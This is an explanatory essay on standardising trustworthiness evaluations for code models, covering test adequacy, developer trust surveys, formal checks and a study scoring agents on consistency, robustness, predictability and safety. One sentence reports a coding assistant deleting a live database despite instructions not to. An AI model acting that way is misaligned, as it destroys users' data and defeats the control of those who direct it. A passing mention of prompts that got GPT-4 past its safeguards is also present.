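# Why trustworthiness evaluations for AI models are hard to standardise, with code models as the test case

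## What trustworthiness means and what a standard evaluation needs

A trustworthiness evaluation is a test or set of tests meant to show whether people have good grounds for relying on an AI model. Researchers, standards bodies and software developers want such evaluations but disagree about what they should measure. Code models are language models that write, complete, repair, review or classify program code. They make a useful test case because a computer can run the code they write and check the result.

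A developer asks a code model for a small Python function that takes two lists of numbers and returns the elements that appear in both, without repeats and in ascending order. She can accept the code it returns, review it first, or discard it and write the function herself. This choice is now routine. Of the developers who use AI coding assistants or agents, 73% do so daily, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), a summary of the programming question-and-answer site's yearly survey.

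*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) printed the function in this example as ChatGPT's answer to an exercise in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming tasks. The function correctly returns [2, 3] from [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], and it passes every test that HumanEval supplies for the exercise. But its return statement turns the sorted list into a set, a Python data type that does not guarantee any order. Very small numbers tend to come out of a set in ascending order anyway, which hides the fault. Given [6, 8, 1] as both inputs, the function returns the three numbers unsorted.

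### Trust and trustworthiness

The developer's decision to accept the function depends on her trust in the model, but whether she should accept it depends on the model's trustworthiness. *Mapping the Trust Terrain* (Khati, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 88 papers, defines trust in a code model as a practitioner's willingness to rely on its output under uncertainty, and trustworthiness as the quality of the system that justifies the reliance. People often confuse the two, and 60% of the 25 practitioners in the paper's survey struggled with the distinction or did not see one. Yet a developer can easily trust a model that is not trustworthy, or distrust one that is.

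Suppose that after a good month with the model, the developer glances at the function, sees a sensible-looking sort and puts it into her program. Her trust is high, but the code is wrong. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) reports a similar mismatch among participants given two security programming tasks, with or without the assistant GitHub Copilot. Nobody's code was fully secure, yet most participants expressed confidence that theirs was. On the task involving OAuth, a protocol for granting one service access to an account on another, only two people in the Copilot group and five in the other group identified their code as insecure.

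Copilot had no statistically significant effect on those self-assessments. By contrast, an older experiment by Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, found that participants with an assistant wrote less secure code and were also more likely to believe it was secure. So it is unclear whether assistants inflate confidence. Both experiments asked people about their own finished code, which is close to, but not the same as, measuring trust in a model. Still, they leave little doubt that confidence is a poor guide to whether code is safe.

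The opposite mismatch, low trust in good code, wastes time instead of causing faults. If the model had returned a correct function, the developer might still have distrusted it because of an earlier mistake, thrown it away and spent half an hour writing her own. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how reviewers judge AI-written changes to shared code, describes this as under-reliance, which means rejecting a useful contribution despite sufficient evidence in its favour.

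Trust in code can change even when the code does not. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), 447 software engineers each reviewed the same four snippets, with randomly varied labels for the author's seniority (junior or senior) and use of AI. The seniority label changed the engineers' opinions of both the code and its author. The AI label changed neither, although earlier studies had found a penalty for disclosing AI use.

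This is why asking users how much they trust a model doesn't measure its trustworthiness. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48.0% of 14,304 respondents said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it, 6.6% trust it for many tasks including important work decisions, and 12.3% do not trust it for most work tasks. These figures don't show which developers are right. The most common answer is sensible, but developers who give it may not act on it. Earlier research cited in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) found that people rely on an AI more when its output is harder to check, which is when mistakes are most likely to go undetected.

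Researchers disagree more deeply about whether trustworthiness belongs to the system itself or depends on how the system is used. Khati and colleagues treat it as intrinsic to the system, an objective quality that evaluators can measure. *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as trustworthy in a given scenario when it satisfies the user's requirements for that scenario. By that definition, the faulty function could be good enough for a colleague who wants the common elements in any order, but not for the developer who asked for a sorted list. If trustworthiness is intrinsic, a laboratory could in principle test a model once and publish the result for everybody, but if it depends on the use, a result means little without a stated use.

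### What a code model does, and what pass@1 counts

A code model learns from a large body of source code to predict the next token, a word or part of one, from the tokens before it. To write a function, it starts with the developer's request and adds one predicted token at a time until the function is complete. The choice among likely tokens usually involves some randomness, so the same request can yield a correct function on one attempt and a faulty one on the next. The prediction step does not check that the program works. Today's coding agents often run their own code and revise it, but somebody still has to decide which tests the code should pass.

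The usual way of scoring such models comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced HumanEval. Each of its 164 hand-written tasks gives the model the opening line of a Python function and a short description of what the function should do, and the model writes the rest. The evaluators' software then runs the function in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty or malicious code can do no damage, and compares its outputs with the correct ones. A task counts as solved only if the function passes every test. The metric called pass@1 is the share of tasks that the model solves with a single attempt; evaluators often draw many attempts per task and average the results to get a steadier figure. Codex, the OpenAI model presented in the paper, scored 28.8%, while the general-purpose GPT-3 scored zero. Those scores are now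 out of date, but the method is still used. *CodeForge-MA* (2026) uses pass@1 under the HumanEval protocol as its primary metric.

Evaluators used to compare a model's code with the text of a reference solution, but now they run the code instead. Text comparison works badly for code because many different programs can do the same job. Chen and colleagues found that incorrect programs often scored higher on textual similarity than working ones.

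However, how much a pass tells us depends on the tests. The list function with the stray set counts as solved on HumanEval and raises the model's pass@1. To find out how common such cases were, Liu and colleagues kept the 164 tasks but raised the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764. They used ChatGPT to propose tricky inputs and then a program to generate many variations on them. Across 26 models, pass rates fell by as much as 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts a model had at each task. Two openly available models that had trailed ChatGPT on the original tests overtook it on the larger set.

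Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company abandoned a widely used benchmark of software engineering tasks. OpenAI audited problems that models often failed, about a quarter of the dataset. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject working solutions, so low scores on those problems were partly due to faulty tests.

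Even flawless tests would not measure everything that matters. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) lists security vulnerabilities, maintainability and readability among the qualities that such scores do not cover. Pass@1 is also an average over a set of tasks, whereas the developer has to judge one function. Four further questions bear on her decision. Robustness concerns whether the model would still have written a correct function if she had worded the request differently or renamed the two lists. Calibration concerns whether the model's stated confidence matches how often it is correct, so that about nine in ten functions like this one are correct if it gives them 90% confidence. Uncertainty concerns whether any number computed from the model, such as the amount of disagreement among several attempts, would have flagged this function for checking. Causality concerns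 why the model got the ordering wrong, and whether changing one factor, such as the prominence of the word "sorted" in the request, would have changed the outcome.

Liebherr and colleagues, like many who write about trust, use "calibrated trust" to mean that a user's trust matches the system's actual trustworthiness. This differs from calibration in the sense just given, which compares a model's confidence with its record of correct answers and doesn't involve the user's attitude.

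### What a standard has to fix

To test whether concrete is strong enough for a building, engineers name a specific property, compressive strength, which is resistance to being crushed. They choose a metric, the force at which a sample fails divided by the area under load. They follow a protocol that fixes the sample's shape, how long it cures (usually 28 days), how damp it stays and how fast the press applies the load. They set a threshold, the strength the design requires.

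An evaluation's result depends on its protocol as well as on what is being measured. European standards label a common grade of concrete C25/30, meaning that the same material has a strength of 25 newtons per square millimetre when tested as a cylinder and 30 when tested as a cube. An engineer who reported "30" without mentioning the shape would mislead a colleague who works with cylinders. Similarly, Liu and colleagues changed the HumanEval protocol by adding tests, and got different scores and a different ranking even though they kept the same property (correct code) and metric (the share of tasks solved).

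With a word like "robustness", even the property is open. Imagine two laboratories that both promise to test whether a code model is robust.

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Writing correct functions when the wording of the request changes | Repairing faulty code when the names of its variables change |
| Metric | Drop in pass@1 between original and reworded requests | Share of faults that the model repairs under every renaming |
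| Protocol | 164 short exercises, one rewording each, about ten tests per exercise | 500 faults from real projects, ten renamings each, the project's full tests |
| Threshold | A drop of no more than 5 percentage points | At least 70% |

Suppose a model solves 80% of Laboratory A's exercises in their original wording and 77% after rewording. The drop is 3 points, so the model passes. At Laboratory B, the same model repairs 80% of the faults under any one renaming, but it misses different faults each time and repairs only 55% under all ten, so it fails. Neither laboratory has made a mistake, and both can truthfully publish a finding about "robustness". A buyer who reads both reports will find opposite conclusions about whether the model is robust.

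Although these laboratories are invented, real methods do vary this widely. For the heading "technical robustness and safety", Liebherr and colleagues list compliance with guidelines from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, adherence to a safety standard for industrial robots, mathematical proof that a neural network stays within set bounds, and searches for the smallest change to an input that makes a system fail. Someone could carry out one of these checks and learn almost nothing about how the system would do on the others.

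Setting a threshold is also difficult because no experiment can determine the right one. A test can show that a model repairs 55% of faults under every renaming, but whether that is enough depends on the consequences of a faulty repair, which differ between a script run once and a system that handles payments. A standards body can still set a threshold, but it has to specify the use and justify the choice on grounds other than measurement.

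A standard would therefore need agreement on all four, and people already disagree about the property. One view is that evaluators should check the code a model writes, since that is what people end up relying on. Another is that they should score the model on separate properties, such as robustness and calibration, because one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct. A third is that they should judge the whole system in which people use the model, including its tests, its reviewers and the consequences of a mistake.

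## What developers mean by a trustworthy code model, and the case for checking the code

When Khati and colleagues asked practitioners to define trust in a model, they most often answered that its code meets the requirements, passes its tests and performs well. This suggests that nobody may need to evaluate the model if developers can establish that the code is good.

### A review of 18 papers and a survey of 25 people

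Khati and colleagues began by searching five databases for work published between January 2002 and November 2024, and found 4,472 records that might concern trust in language models for software engineering. Screening by title left 3,186 because it let through anything with a phrase like "deep learning" in it, so the steep drop to 23 after screening by abstract means little. They added six more papers, mostly by following up references, and kept 18 after reading them all in full. Only five of the 18 define trust, and all five borrow their definition from other fields. Four of them treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will achieve a person's goal in an uncertain situation that leaves the person vulnerable. The fifth defines it as how confident a user is in an AI system's recommendations and how willing they are to act on them.

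Neither definition mentions code, so the researchers also asked practitioners. They contacted 96 people, received 48 responses and discarded 23 as incomplete or poor. Of the remaining 25 respondents, ten were students, five were researchers, four were engineers and three were professors. Eighteen of the 25 had used language models for software work for two years or less.

The developers' definitions of trust fell into five themes. Correctness and performance came up most often, and 75% of those who answered about test generation mentioned it. About a quarter of the answers on code generation mentioned code that is easy to understand. Some people mentioned security, including one who wanted a model that does not intentionally undermine the systems it writes code for. Nobody mentioned security when defining trust in generated tests. Others wanted output they could use directly or learn from.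 Consistency over a long period came up least.

In several other answers, trust meant relying on a model's code without checking it. One respondent would trust a model if they felt comfortable sending its code to colleagues for review without verifying it first. Others, mostly novices, judged their trust by how likely they were to accept output without studying it. Most of the 25 respondents did not clearly separate trust from trustworthiness, so it is hard to know how many were describing the model and how many their own habits.

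Respondents answered only about tasks they had used a model for. The published percentages are consistent with 17 answers on code generation, 8 on test generation and 11 on program repair. The table adds a 95% interval for each result, which is the range of true shares that would be compatible with it if the respondents were a random sample.

| Task | Answers | Trust the model | 95% interval | Chose accuracy as a factor in trust | Next most chosen factor |
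|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 17 | 52.9% | 31–74% | 94% | Controllability and robustness, 58.8% each |
| Test generation | 8 | 75% | 41–93% | 100% | Controllability, 75% |
| Program repair | 11 | 54.5% | 28–79% | 100% | Interpretability, 72.7% |

Khati and colleagues conclude from these figures that trust depends on the task. They may be right, but the intervals overlap almost completely, and if two of the eight people in the middle row had answered differently, 75% would have become 50%. The second choices also rest on too few answers. Eight votes out of eleven can't establish that people want to understand a repair and to steer what a model generates, though this is plausible. The researchers chose whom to approach, so the respondents were not a random sample. The paper also contains at least one mistake, as it reports that 99.8% of participants use language models weekly,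 which is impossible with 25 participants.

The result on accuracy is more reliable. Sixteen out of 17 is consistent with a true share of at least about 73%, and answers on the other two tasks were unanimous. Twenty-four of the 25 thought several measures would capture trust better than one, although few existing evaluations combine them.

### Larger surveys, different questions

The largest surveys of developers word the question differently. Stack Overflow asks about trust every year, and ADTmag (2026), a trade publication, reports the 2025 results. DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, also asks about trust. DORA's *Survey Questions* gives the wording, *How are developers using AI?* (Salva, 2025) gives the sample size, and TechTarget (2025) reports the results. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code and so has an interest in the answer, ran a smaller survey. Its *State of Code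 Developer Survey report* (2026) describes the sample, and ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* covers the findings.

| Survey | What respondents rated | Sample | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, 2025 | The accuracy of AI tools, from high trust to high distrust | More than 49,000 in the whole survey | 33% trust it, 3% of them highly counted among all respondents; 46% distrust it |
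| Stack Overflow, 2026 | "the output from AI tools or AI agents as part of your workflow" | 14,304 | 48.0% trust it when they can easily verify it; 16.3% for many tasks but not important decisions; 16.3% for low-risk tasks only; 6.6% for many tasks including important decisions; 12.3% not for most tasks |
| DORA, 2025 | "the quality of AI-generated output at work", from "not at all" to "a great deal" | Nearly 5,000 | 70% trust it somewhat or more; 30% a little or not at all |
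| Sonar, 2025 | Whether they fully trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct | 1,149 | 96% do not |

These questions measure different things. In 2025, a third of Stack Overflow's respondents trusted AI output, compared with 70% of DORA's, but Stack Overflow's respondents could choose distrust or stay neutral, while DORA's could only say how much trust they had. DORA also asked about "output at work", which includes emails and meeting notes as well as code. An earlier version of DORA's *Survey Questions* asked about code specifically, but the 2025 version did not. Google Cloud (2025) nevertheless presents the remaining 30% as people with little or no trust in AI-generated code.

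Stack Overflow reports that the share of respondents with some level of trust rose from 31% to more than 87% in a year, but most of that rise could come from the new answer options. A developer who tests everything a model gives her might have said in 2025 that she somewhat distrusts its accuracy. In 2026 she could say that she trusts the output when she can easily verify it, and be counted as trusting without having changed her mind. Earlier years are also hard to compare. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) puts trust among people learning to code at 49.1% in 2024 and 37.4% in 2025, but notes that a new neutral option shifted some answers.

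These samples aren't random either. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out that Stack Overflow promotes its survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent visitors are more likely to take part. Collecting fourteen thousand answers makes the percentages precise but doesn't correct for this bias.

Across the surveys, very few developers express nearly unconditional trust in AI, however the question is phrased. Only 3% of Stack Overflow's respondents highly trusted AI accuracy in 2025, and 6.6% would rely on AI for important decisions in 2026. About 4% of Sonar's respondents fully trust AI-generated code to be correct. The most popular answer in 2026 makes trust depend on verification, which is close to the view that only the code needs checking.

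### Why the author might not matter

Finding the prime factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check a suggested answer of 83 and 97 by multiplying them, regardless of where the suggestion came from. The case for checking code applies the same reasoning to programs. A program's behaviour depends on its text and the machine that runs it, not on who wrote it. So if the developer can show that the list function returns the right answer for every pair of lists, she learns nothing more about that function from the model's average score or its confidence.

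Lyu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Programming*, ask when a team can trust generated code enough to merge it into its own. Part of their answer is to run automatic repair tools on the generated code, which would also supply evidence that it is correct, such as a record of passing a curated set of tests. Because this evidence is about the code, it stays valid if the company replaces the model, whereas a robustness score for the old model would not carry over. Teams already apply the same checks to code from colleagues, so they don't need a separate theory of what makes a machine trustworthy.

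The argument applies even to a model with bad intentions. The respondent who worried that a model might undermine the system would need to know a great deal about the model to rule that out. A sufficiently thorough check of the code would rule it out for that code, because the check would find a fault whatever its cause.

### What tests, reviews and proofs guarantee

This depends on the tests being "sufficiently thorough". A passed test shows only that the code gave the right answer for the chosen input in that environment. Even two lists of three 32-bit integers each, a common size for numbers in software, have about 6 × 10^57 possible combinations, which is too many to test.

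Testers can still estimate how often the code fails. If a function is wrong on a share p of inputs and testers draw N inputs at random, it passes every test with probability (1 − p)^N. A function that fails on 5% of inputs passes all ten of ten tests about 60% of the time, and almost never passes all of 764. When a function passes a large number N of random tests, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below roughly 3/N, which is 0.4% for 764 tests.

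But the test inputs have to resemble what users will supply. The whole numbers from 0 to 7 come out of a set in order in the standard version of Python, so a tester who gave the faulty list function only those numbers could run a million tests and never see it fail.

A reviewer reads the code and compares it with what she wanted. She may notice problems that the tests don't cover, such as a missing permission check or a misread requirement. But she can also miss problems, and the value of her review depends on her skill and attention.

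Formal verification is the most ambitious check. An engineer writes a specification, a precise statement of what the output must satisfy for every permitted input. For the list function, call the inputs A and B and the output R. Two conditions are enough:

- R is a list in which each element is smaller than the next.
- A number appears in R if, and only if, it appears in both A and B.

The condition on order also excludes repeats, since no number is smaller than itself. The engineer, or a program working for her, then writes a proof that the code meets both conditions, and a proof checker confirms each step. Nobody could prove this of the faulty function, because the set it returns has no guaranteed order. A valid proof covers every possible pair of lists, provided that the programming language and the hardware match the proof's assumptions. A code model can write the proof too. The checker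 rejects invalid steps no matter who wrote them, so the developer doesn't have to trust the model to get either the code or the proof right.

For a function with a complete specification and a checked proof, then, the argument succeeds. Most code has neither.

### Where the checks fall short

The tests that researchers and developers use often cover too few cases. HumanEval scores fell when Liu and colleagues added more tests, and they also found faults in the benchmark's own reference solutions for 18 of its 164 exercises. These solutions were short functions that people had written as the standard of correctness. Changing the tests in this way also changes which answers count as correct, and therefore how well calibrated a model appears.

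More realistic benchmarks have the same problem. They take tasks from real software projects, where a change can involve many files and the tests were not written to grade outsiders' solutions. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, 35.5% of the problems examined had tests that required particular implementation details, and 18.8% had tests for features that the task description did not mention. Because the audit covered only problems that models often failed, these rates don't apply to the whole benchmark.

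Passing tests is also weaker evidence of correctness when the programmer kept trying until the code passed. Lyu and colleagues describe this problem in automated program repair, where older tools search through candidate fixes until one passes the given tests, and that fix may fail other tests. If each faulty attempt has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 independent faulty attempts passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A coding agent that runs the tests and revises its work faces a similar problem, although its attempts are not independent and many revisions are real improvements. Some repair tools reduce the problem by analysing the code to derive general conditions from the individual tests. Keeping some tests hidden from the agent also helps.

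A proof shows only that code meets its specification, and the specification itself can be wrong. Suppose the engineer writes the second condition for the list function carelessly, and requires only that every number in R appears in both inputs. A function that always returns an empty list now satisfies the specification, and the proof checker will confirm it. Spotting the gap is easy with two conditions but much harder with hundreds. Lyu and colleagues note that software engineers are reluctant to write formal specifications and that large systems usually have no formal description of what they should do. A model could draft one from the developer's request, but she would again have to read a model's output and decide whether to believe it.

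Review needs no formal statement of what the developer wants, but it takes time. In the Sonar survey, fewer than half of developers said they review AI-generated code before committing it to the project's shared history, and 38% said it takes more effort to review than a colleague's code. A survey of 28,945 developers by the toolmaker JetBrains found that 58% have to spend more time reviewing AI output, according to the Chinese report *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (IT之家, 2026). Khati and colleagues found more diligence, with respondents reporting in 80.6% of answers that they often review generated code. But "often" is a broad category, and their sample was tiny.

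People who review the code can still miss faults. In the security experiment with Copilot described earlier, nobody produced fully secure code and few noticed. Experience may also matter. IT之家 reports that 60% of developers with one or two years of experience rate AI solutions as better than their own, against 47% of those with 16 years or more. If less experienced developers accept more AI code because they see fewer problems in it, they are the least able to do the 
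checking they especially need.

*Measuring LLM Trust Allocation Across Conflicting Software Artifacts* (Ulfat, Sabit and Hossain, 2026) gives a good reason not to accept a model's review of code in place of a test. Using 456 Java methods (functions) from 25 real systems, the researchers planted faults in the documentation, the code or both, and asked seven models which material was unreliable. The models detected 67% to 94% of the faults in documentation. When the documentation was right and only the code was wrong, detection fell by 21 to 43 percentage points. A developer who has written a clear request and received a faulty function is in that situation. The models' confidence was little help, since six of the seven were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The models could only read the material, and one that could run the code might have done better, as might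 newer models.

### When checks are imperfect, the author matters again

The effect of these gaps depends on how often the model writes faulty code. Suppose a model writes 1,000 functions, 20% of them faulty, and a check accepts all the good ones but misses one faulty function in ten. The team ends up with 800 good functions and 20 faulty ones, so 2.4% of the functions it accepts are faulty. If another model writes faulty functions only 2% of the time, the same check leaves the team with 980 good functions and 2 faulty ones. That is a fault rate of 0.2%, about a twelfth of the rate for the weaker model.

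In general, if f is the share of faulty code that the model writes and m is the share of faults that the check misses, the share of accepted code that is faulty is

fm / (fm + 1 − f).

The model's error rate stops affecting the number of undetected faults only when m, the rate at which checking misses faults, is zero. A valid proof that the code meets a complete specification achieves this, within the proof's assumptions, but testing and review do not. The value of m can also depend on the model. In Sonar's survey, 61% of respondents agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable. A model that makes fewer but more plausible mistakes could leave its users with more undetected faults than one whose mistakes are easier to spot.

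Defenders of checking code can fairly reply that weak tests are a reason to write better ones. Liu and colleagues produced most of theirs automatically, but they had reference solutions to supply the expected answers, and a developer asking for new code usually has none. Defenders can also say that incomplete specifications affect every evaluation. Someone who scores a model's robustness or calibration also has to decide which answers are correct, and any mistake in that decision will affect the scores. They are right, so scoring models cannot replace checking code, but the checks are still incomplete.

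They might add that teams have always accepted some faults from human colleagues, and can focus their checking where faults would do the most harm. A payment system needs proofs and two reviewers, while a one-off script may need only a glance. This is the most practical reply, but it gives up the original claim, because the team needs information about the code's author to decide how much checking is enough. It needs to know roughly how often the model is wrong and on what kind of task.

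### What would show that checking is enough

Researchers could test the claim directly by taking code from people and from several models with very different error rates, and putting it all through the same tests, reviews and proofs without telling reviewers who wrote it. They would then follow the accepted code in use for months and count the faults they found. They would also plant known faults to measure how many each check misses, and record the hours spent and the good code rejected, since a team can avoid every fault by accepting no code. If accepted code turned out equally reliable whoever wrote it, and the time spent and amount of good code rejected were acceptable, developers would have little reason to care whether the model was trustworthy.

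Such a study would have to be large. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one accepted function in 1,000 is faulty, researchers would need to follow about 3,000 accepted functions and find no fault in any. For one in a million, they would need about three million. The result would hold only for the kinds of code and the checks in the study, so a team that reviews less carefully could not rely on it.

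## The case for scoring a model on separate properties

A team that can't check all of a model's answers has to choose which ones to check, so it needs to know how the model fails as well as how often. Suppose two code models both score 80% on pass@1. The first solves the same 80 tasks out of 100 every time and fails the other 20, perhaps because they all involve time zones. The second solves any given task about four times in five, and nobody can predict which attempts will fail. Users can learn to keep the first model away from time zones, but they have to check everything the second one writes.

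*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about agents, models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as searching the web or changing a database. Accuracy, the share of tasks completed correctly, also gives every failure the same weight, whether the agent made a formatting mistake or deleted someone's files. One of the paper's examples is Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

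Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear reactors require more than good average performance. The US aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and the systems that shut down a reactor have to respond the same way every time. Rabanser and colleagues reviewed practice in several such industries and found four recurring concerns, which are consistency (whether a system behaves the same way each time), robustness (whether it copes with changed conditions), predictability (whether it can detect when it is likely to fail) and safety (how much harm its failures do). Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), who specialise in reliability engineering, likewise write in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that average accuracy on a benchmark measures what a system can do, not how dependably it will perform over repeated use.

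The last step in the argument is that evaluators can compute a number for each concern, which would give a standard something definite to require. Researchers at Princeton University offered their framework for this purpose in a comment on a draft from NIST, the US standards agency, and argued that today's benchmarks measure almost nothing but accuracy.

### Earlier scorecards

Scorecards predate agents. In 2022, Stanford researchers published HELM (*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*), which scored 30 models on seven metrics: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. DecodingTrust examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 from eight perspectives, including privacy and stereotyping. GPT-4 usually did better on standard tests but was easier to mislead with prompts written to get around its safeguards, which a single score would not have shown. TrustLLM, from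 2024, compared 16 models on truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. It found that more useful models tended to be more trustworthy, a result that critics can cite against separate scores.

These benchmarks mostly scored single answers to questions. In *New Paper*, a blog post about an early version of their study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan credit HELM with widening what benchmarks measure. Their own list omits fairness and privacy as separate headings, so they call what they measure reliability rather than trustworthiness. But it adds what an agent does on the way to an answer and what happens when someone runs the same task again.

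### Twelve metrics for four concerns

Each of the twelve metrics runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What evaluators compare or count |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure on repeated runs of the same task |
| | Action mix | How often each type of action occurs in different runs |
| | Action order | The sequence of actions in different runs |
| | Resources | Cost, time and similar quantities in different runs |
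| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with and without simulated tool failures |
| | Environment | Accuracy with and without changes to data formats and tool interfaces |
| | Prompt | Accuracy on original and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Confidence on tasks the agent completed and on tasks it failed |
| | Brier score | Confidence and outcome, task by task |
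| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks on which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm severity | How serious the violations were when they happened |

Rabanser and colleagues applied these metrics to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, using two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench's airline tasks, a customer service agent talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. The researchers kept 26 of these 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the rest.

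Every agent attempted every task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers set its temperature to zero to minimise randomness in choosing each token. Runs can still differ because of small rounding differences and changes in server load, but ordinary use at higher temperatures may be less consistent than the study suggests. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote five rewordings of each task, with typos and abbreviations. In separate runs, the researchers made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%, or changed details such as date formats and data field names. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also read records of the agents' actions and judged which rules they had broken, so the safety scores depend on GPT-4o's reliability.

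Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. The results do not measure this. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim is valid only if it includes a definition of failure, a description of the conditions and documented evidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept the classical definition but argue that nobody can apply it to agents yet, because people can ask an agent for almost anything and there is no agreement on what counts as failure. They offer their metrics as a working substitute, and point out that software engineers also counted defects before they had a theory of them.

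### How the consistency scores work

To score outcome consistency, evaluators run a task several times, find the share of runs p that succeed, and compute

(2p − 1)².

A success rate of 100% scores 1, 80% scores 0.36, and 50% scores 0, since an agent that succeeds half the time is as unpredictable as possible. A success rate of 0% also scores 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The metric deliberately measures only whether runs of the same task end the same way, since accuracy already measures how often they succeed. The agent's score is the average over all tasks, so the steady model described earlier scores 1 and the erratic one scores 0.36, although both have an accuracy of 80%.

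Which model is better depends on how users check its work. If they have tests that reject every wrong answer, the erratic model can retry and solve about 99% of tasks within three attempts (1 − 0.2³), while the steady model stays at 80% however often it retries. But if nobody checks and the same task has to succeed five times, the erratic model gets all five right only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), while the steady model still does so on 80% of tasks. So a low consistency score matters less for code that has good tests than for an airline's refunds.

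The number of runs also affects the score. Five runs can't split evenly between success and failure, so a task on which the agent's true success rate is 50% will never score 0. It will score 0.2 on average, so the metric makes unpredictable agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. More runs would shrink this error but cost more.

An early version of the formula contained a statistical mistake, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the site where the researchers publish their scores. That version gave 0 to every task unless all runs had the same result, so four successes in five counted the same as three. Several readers noticed the mistake, and the researchers replaced the formula with the present one. They had fixed their list of metrics before running any experiments, which guards against picking metrics that favour a conclusion but not against mistakes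 in a formula.

One of the two metrics for actions compares which actions an agent takes, and the other compares their order. If a coding agent reads a file, edits it and runs the tests, then on the next run tests first, reads the file and edits it, the mix of actions is identical and scores 1. To score the order, evaluators count the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other, divide by the length of the longer sequence, and subtract the result from 1. Here that gives 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. To score resource use, they divide the standard deviation of each quantity by its mean, average these ratios to get v, and compute e^(−v). If the ratios average 0.5, the agent scores about 0.61.

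### What the 15 models scored

Averaged over τ-bench and GAIA, accuracy ranged from 16.7% for the weakest agent to 80.0% for the strongest, and overall reliability ranged from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in capability produced only small improvements in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, where the agent has a fixed set of tools, and barely on the more open-ended GAIA.

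Results differed across the four dimensions. Agents often failed when they repeated a task they could complete, and they tended to choose similar actions in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways of approaching a task. Most agents handled tool failures and changed formats well, but some lost accuracy when the researchers only reworded the instructions. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to the tasks it will get right, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Recent models also broke fewer rules, though wrong charges or refunds remained the most common violation.

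An agent's profile can change a good deal from one kind of task to another. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other. Neither benchmark is mainly about programming, and the researchers used only one set of supporting software for each, so a coding agent built on the same model might not score alike. They plan to test coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The study covers models released up to May 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since.

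The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on the scales. The weakest agent already scored 0.69 for reliability, so it could gain at most 0.31, while its accuracy could rise by 83 points. The agent with the highest reliability had an accuracy of 74.6%. From the first agent to the second, accuracy closed 70% of the gap to a perfect score and reliability closed 58%. Reliability still lags on this comparison, but by much less than in the raw figures.

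Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that the trend in their early results will continue in a straight line, which would make agents fully reliable within three years. They expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before, though they don't present this as a finding.

### How the total is built

The researchers give each agent a single score by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability with equal weight. The consistency score is an average of outcomes, actions and resources. The two action metrics together get one third of the weight, so that actions don't count twice. Robustness is the average of its three metrics. Predictability is the Brier score alone, since that already reflects both calibration and discrimination.

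Claude 3 Haiku completed 20.5% of the tasks on τ-bench, according to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page. It scored 0.74 for consistency, 0.38 for predictability and 0.98 for robustness, which average to 0.70. Its robustness is high because rewording and faults barely reduced its already low completion rate. A buyer who saw only the average would not know that the agent fails about four tasks in five, so Rabanser and colleagues want people to report reliability alongside accuracy, not in place of it.

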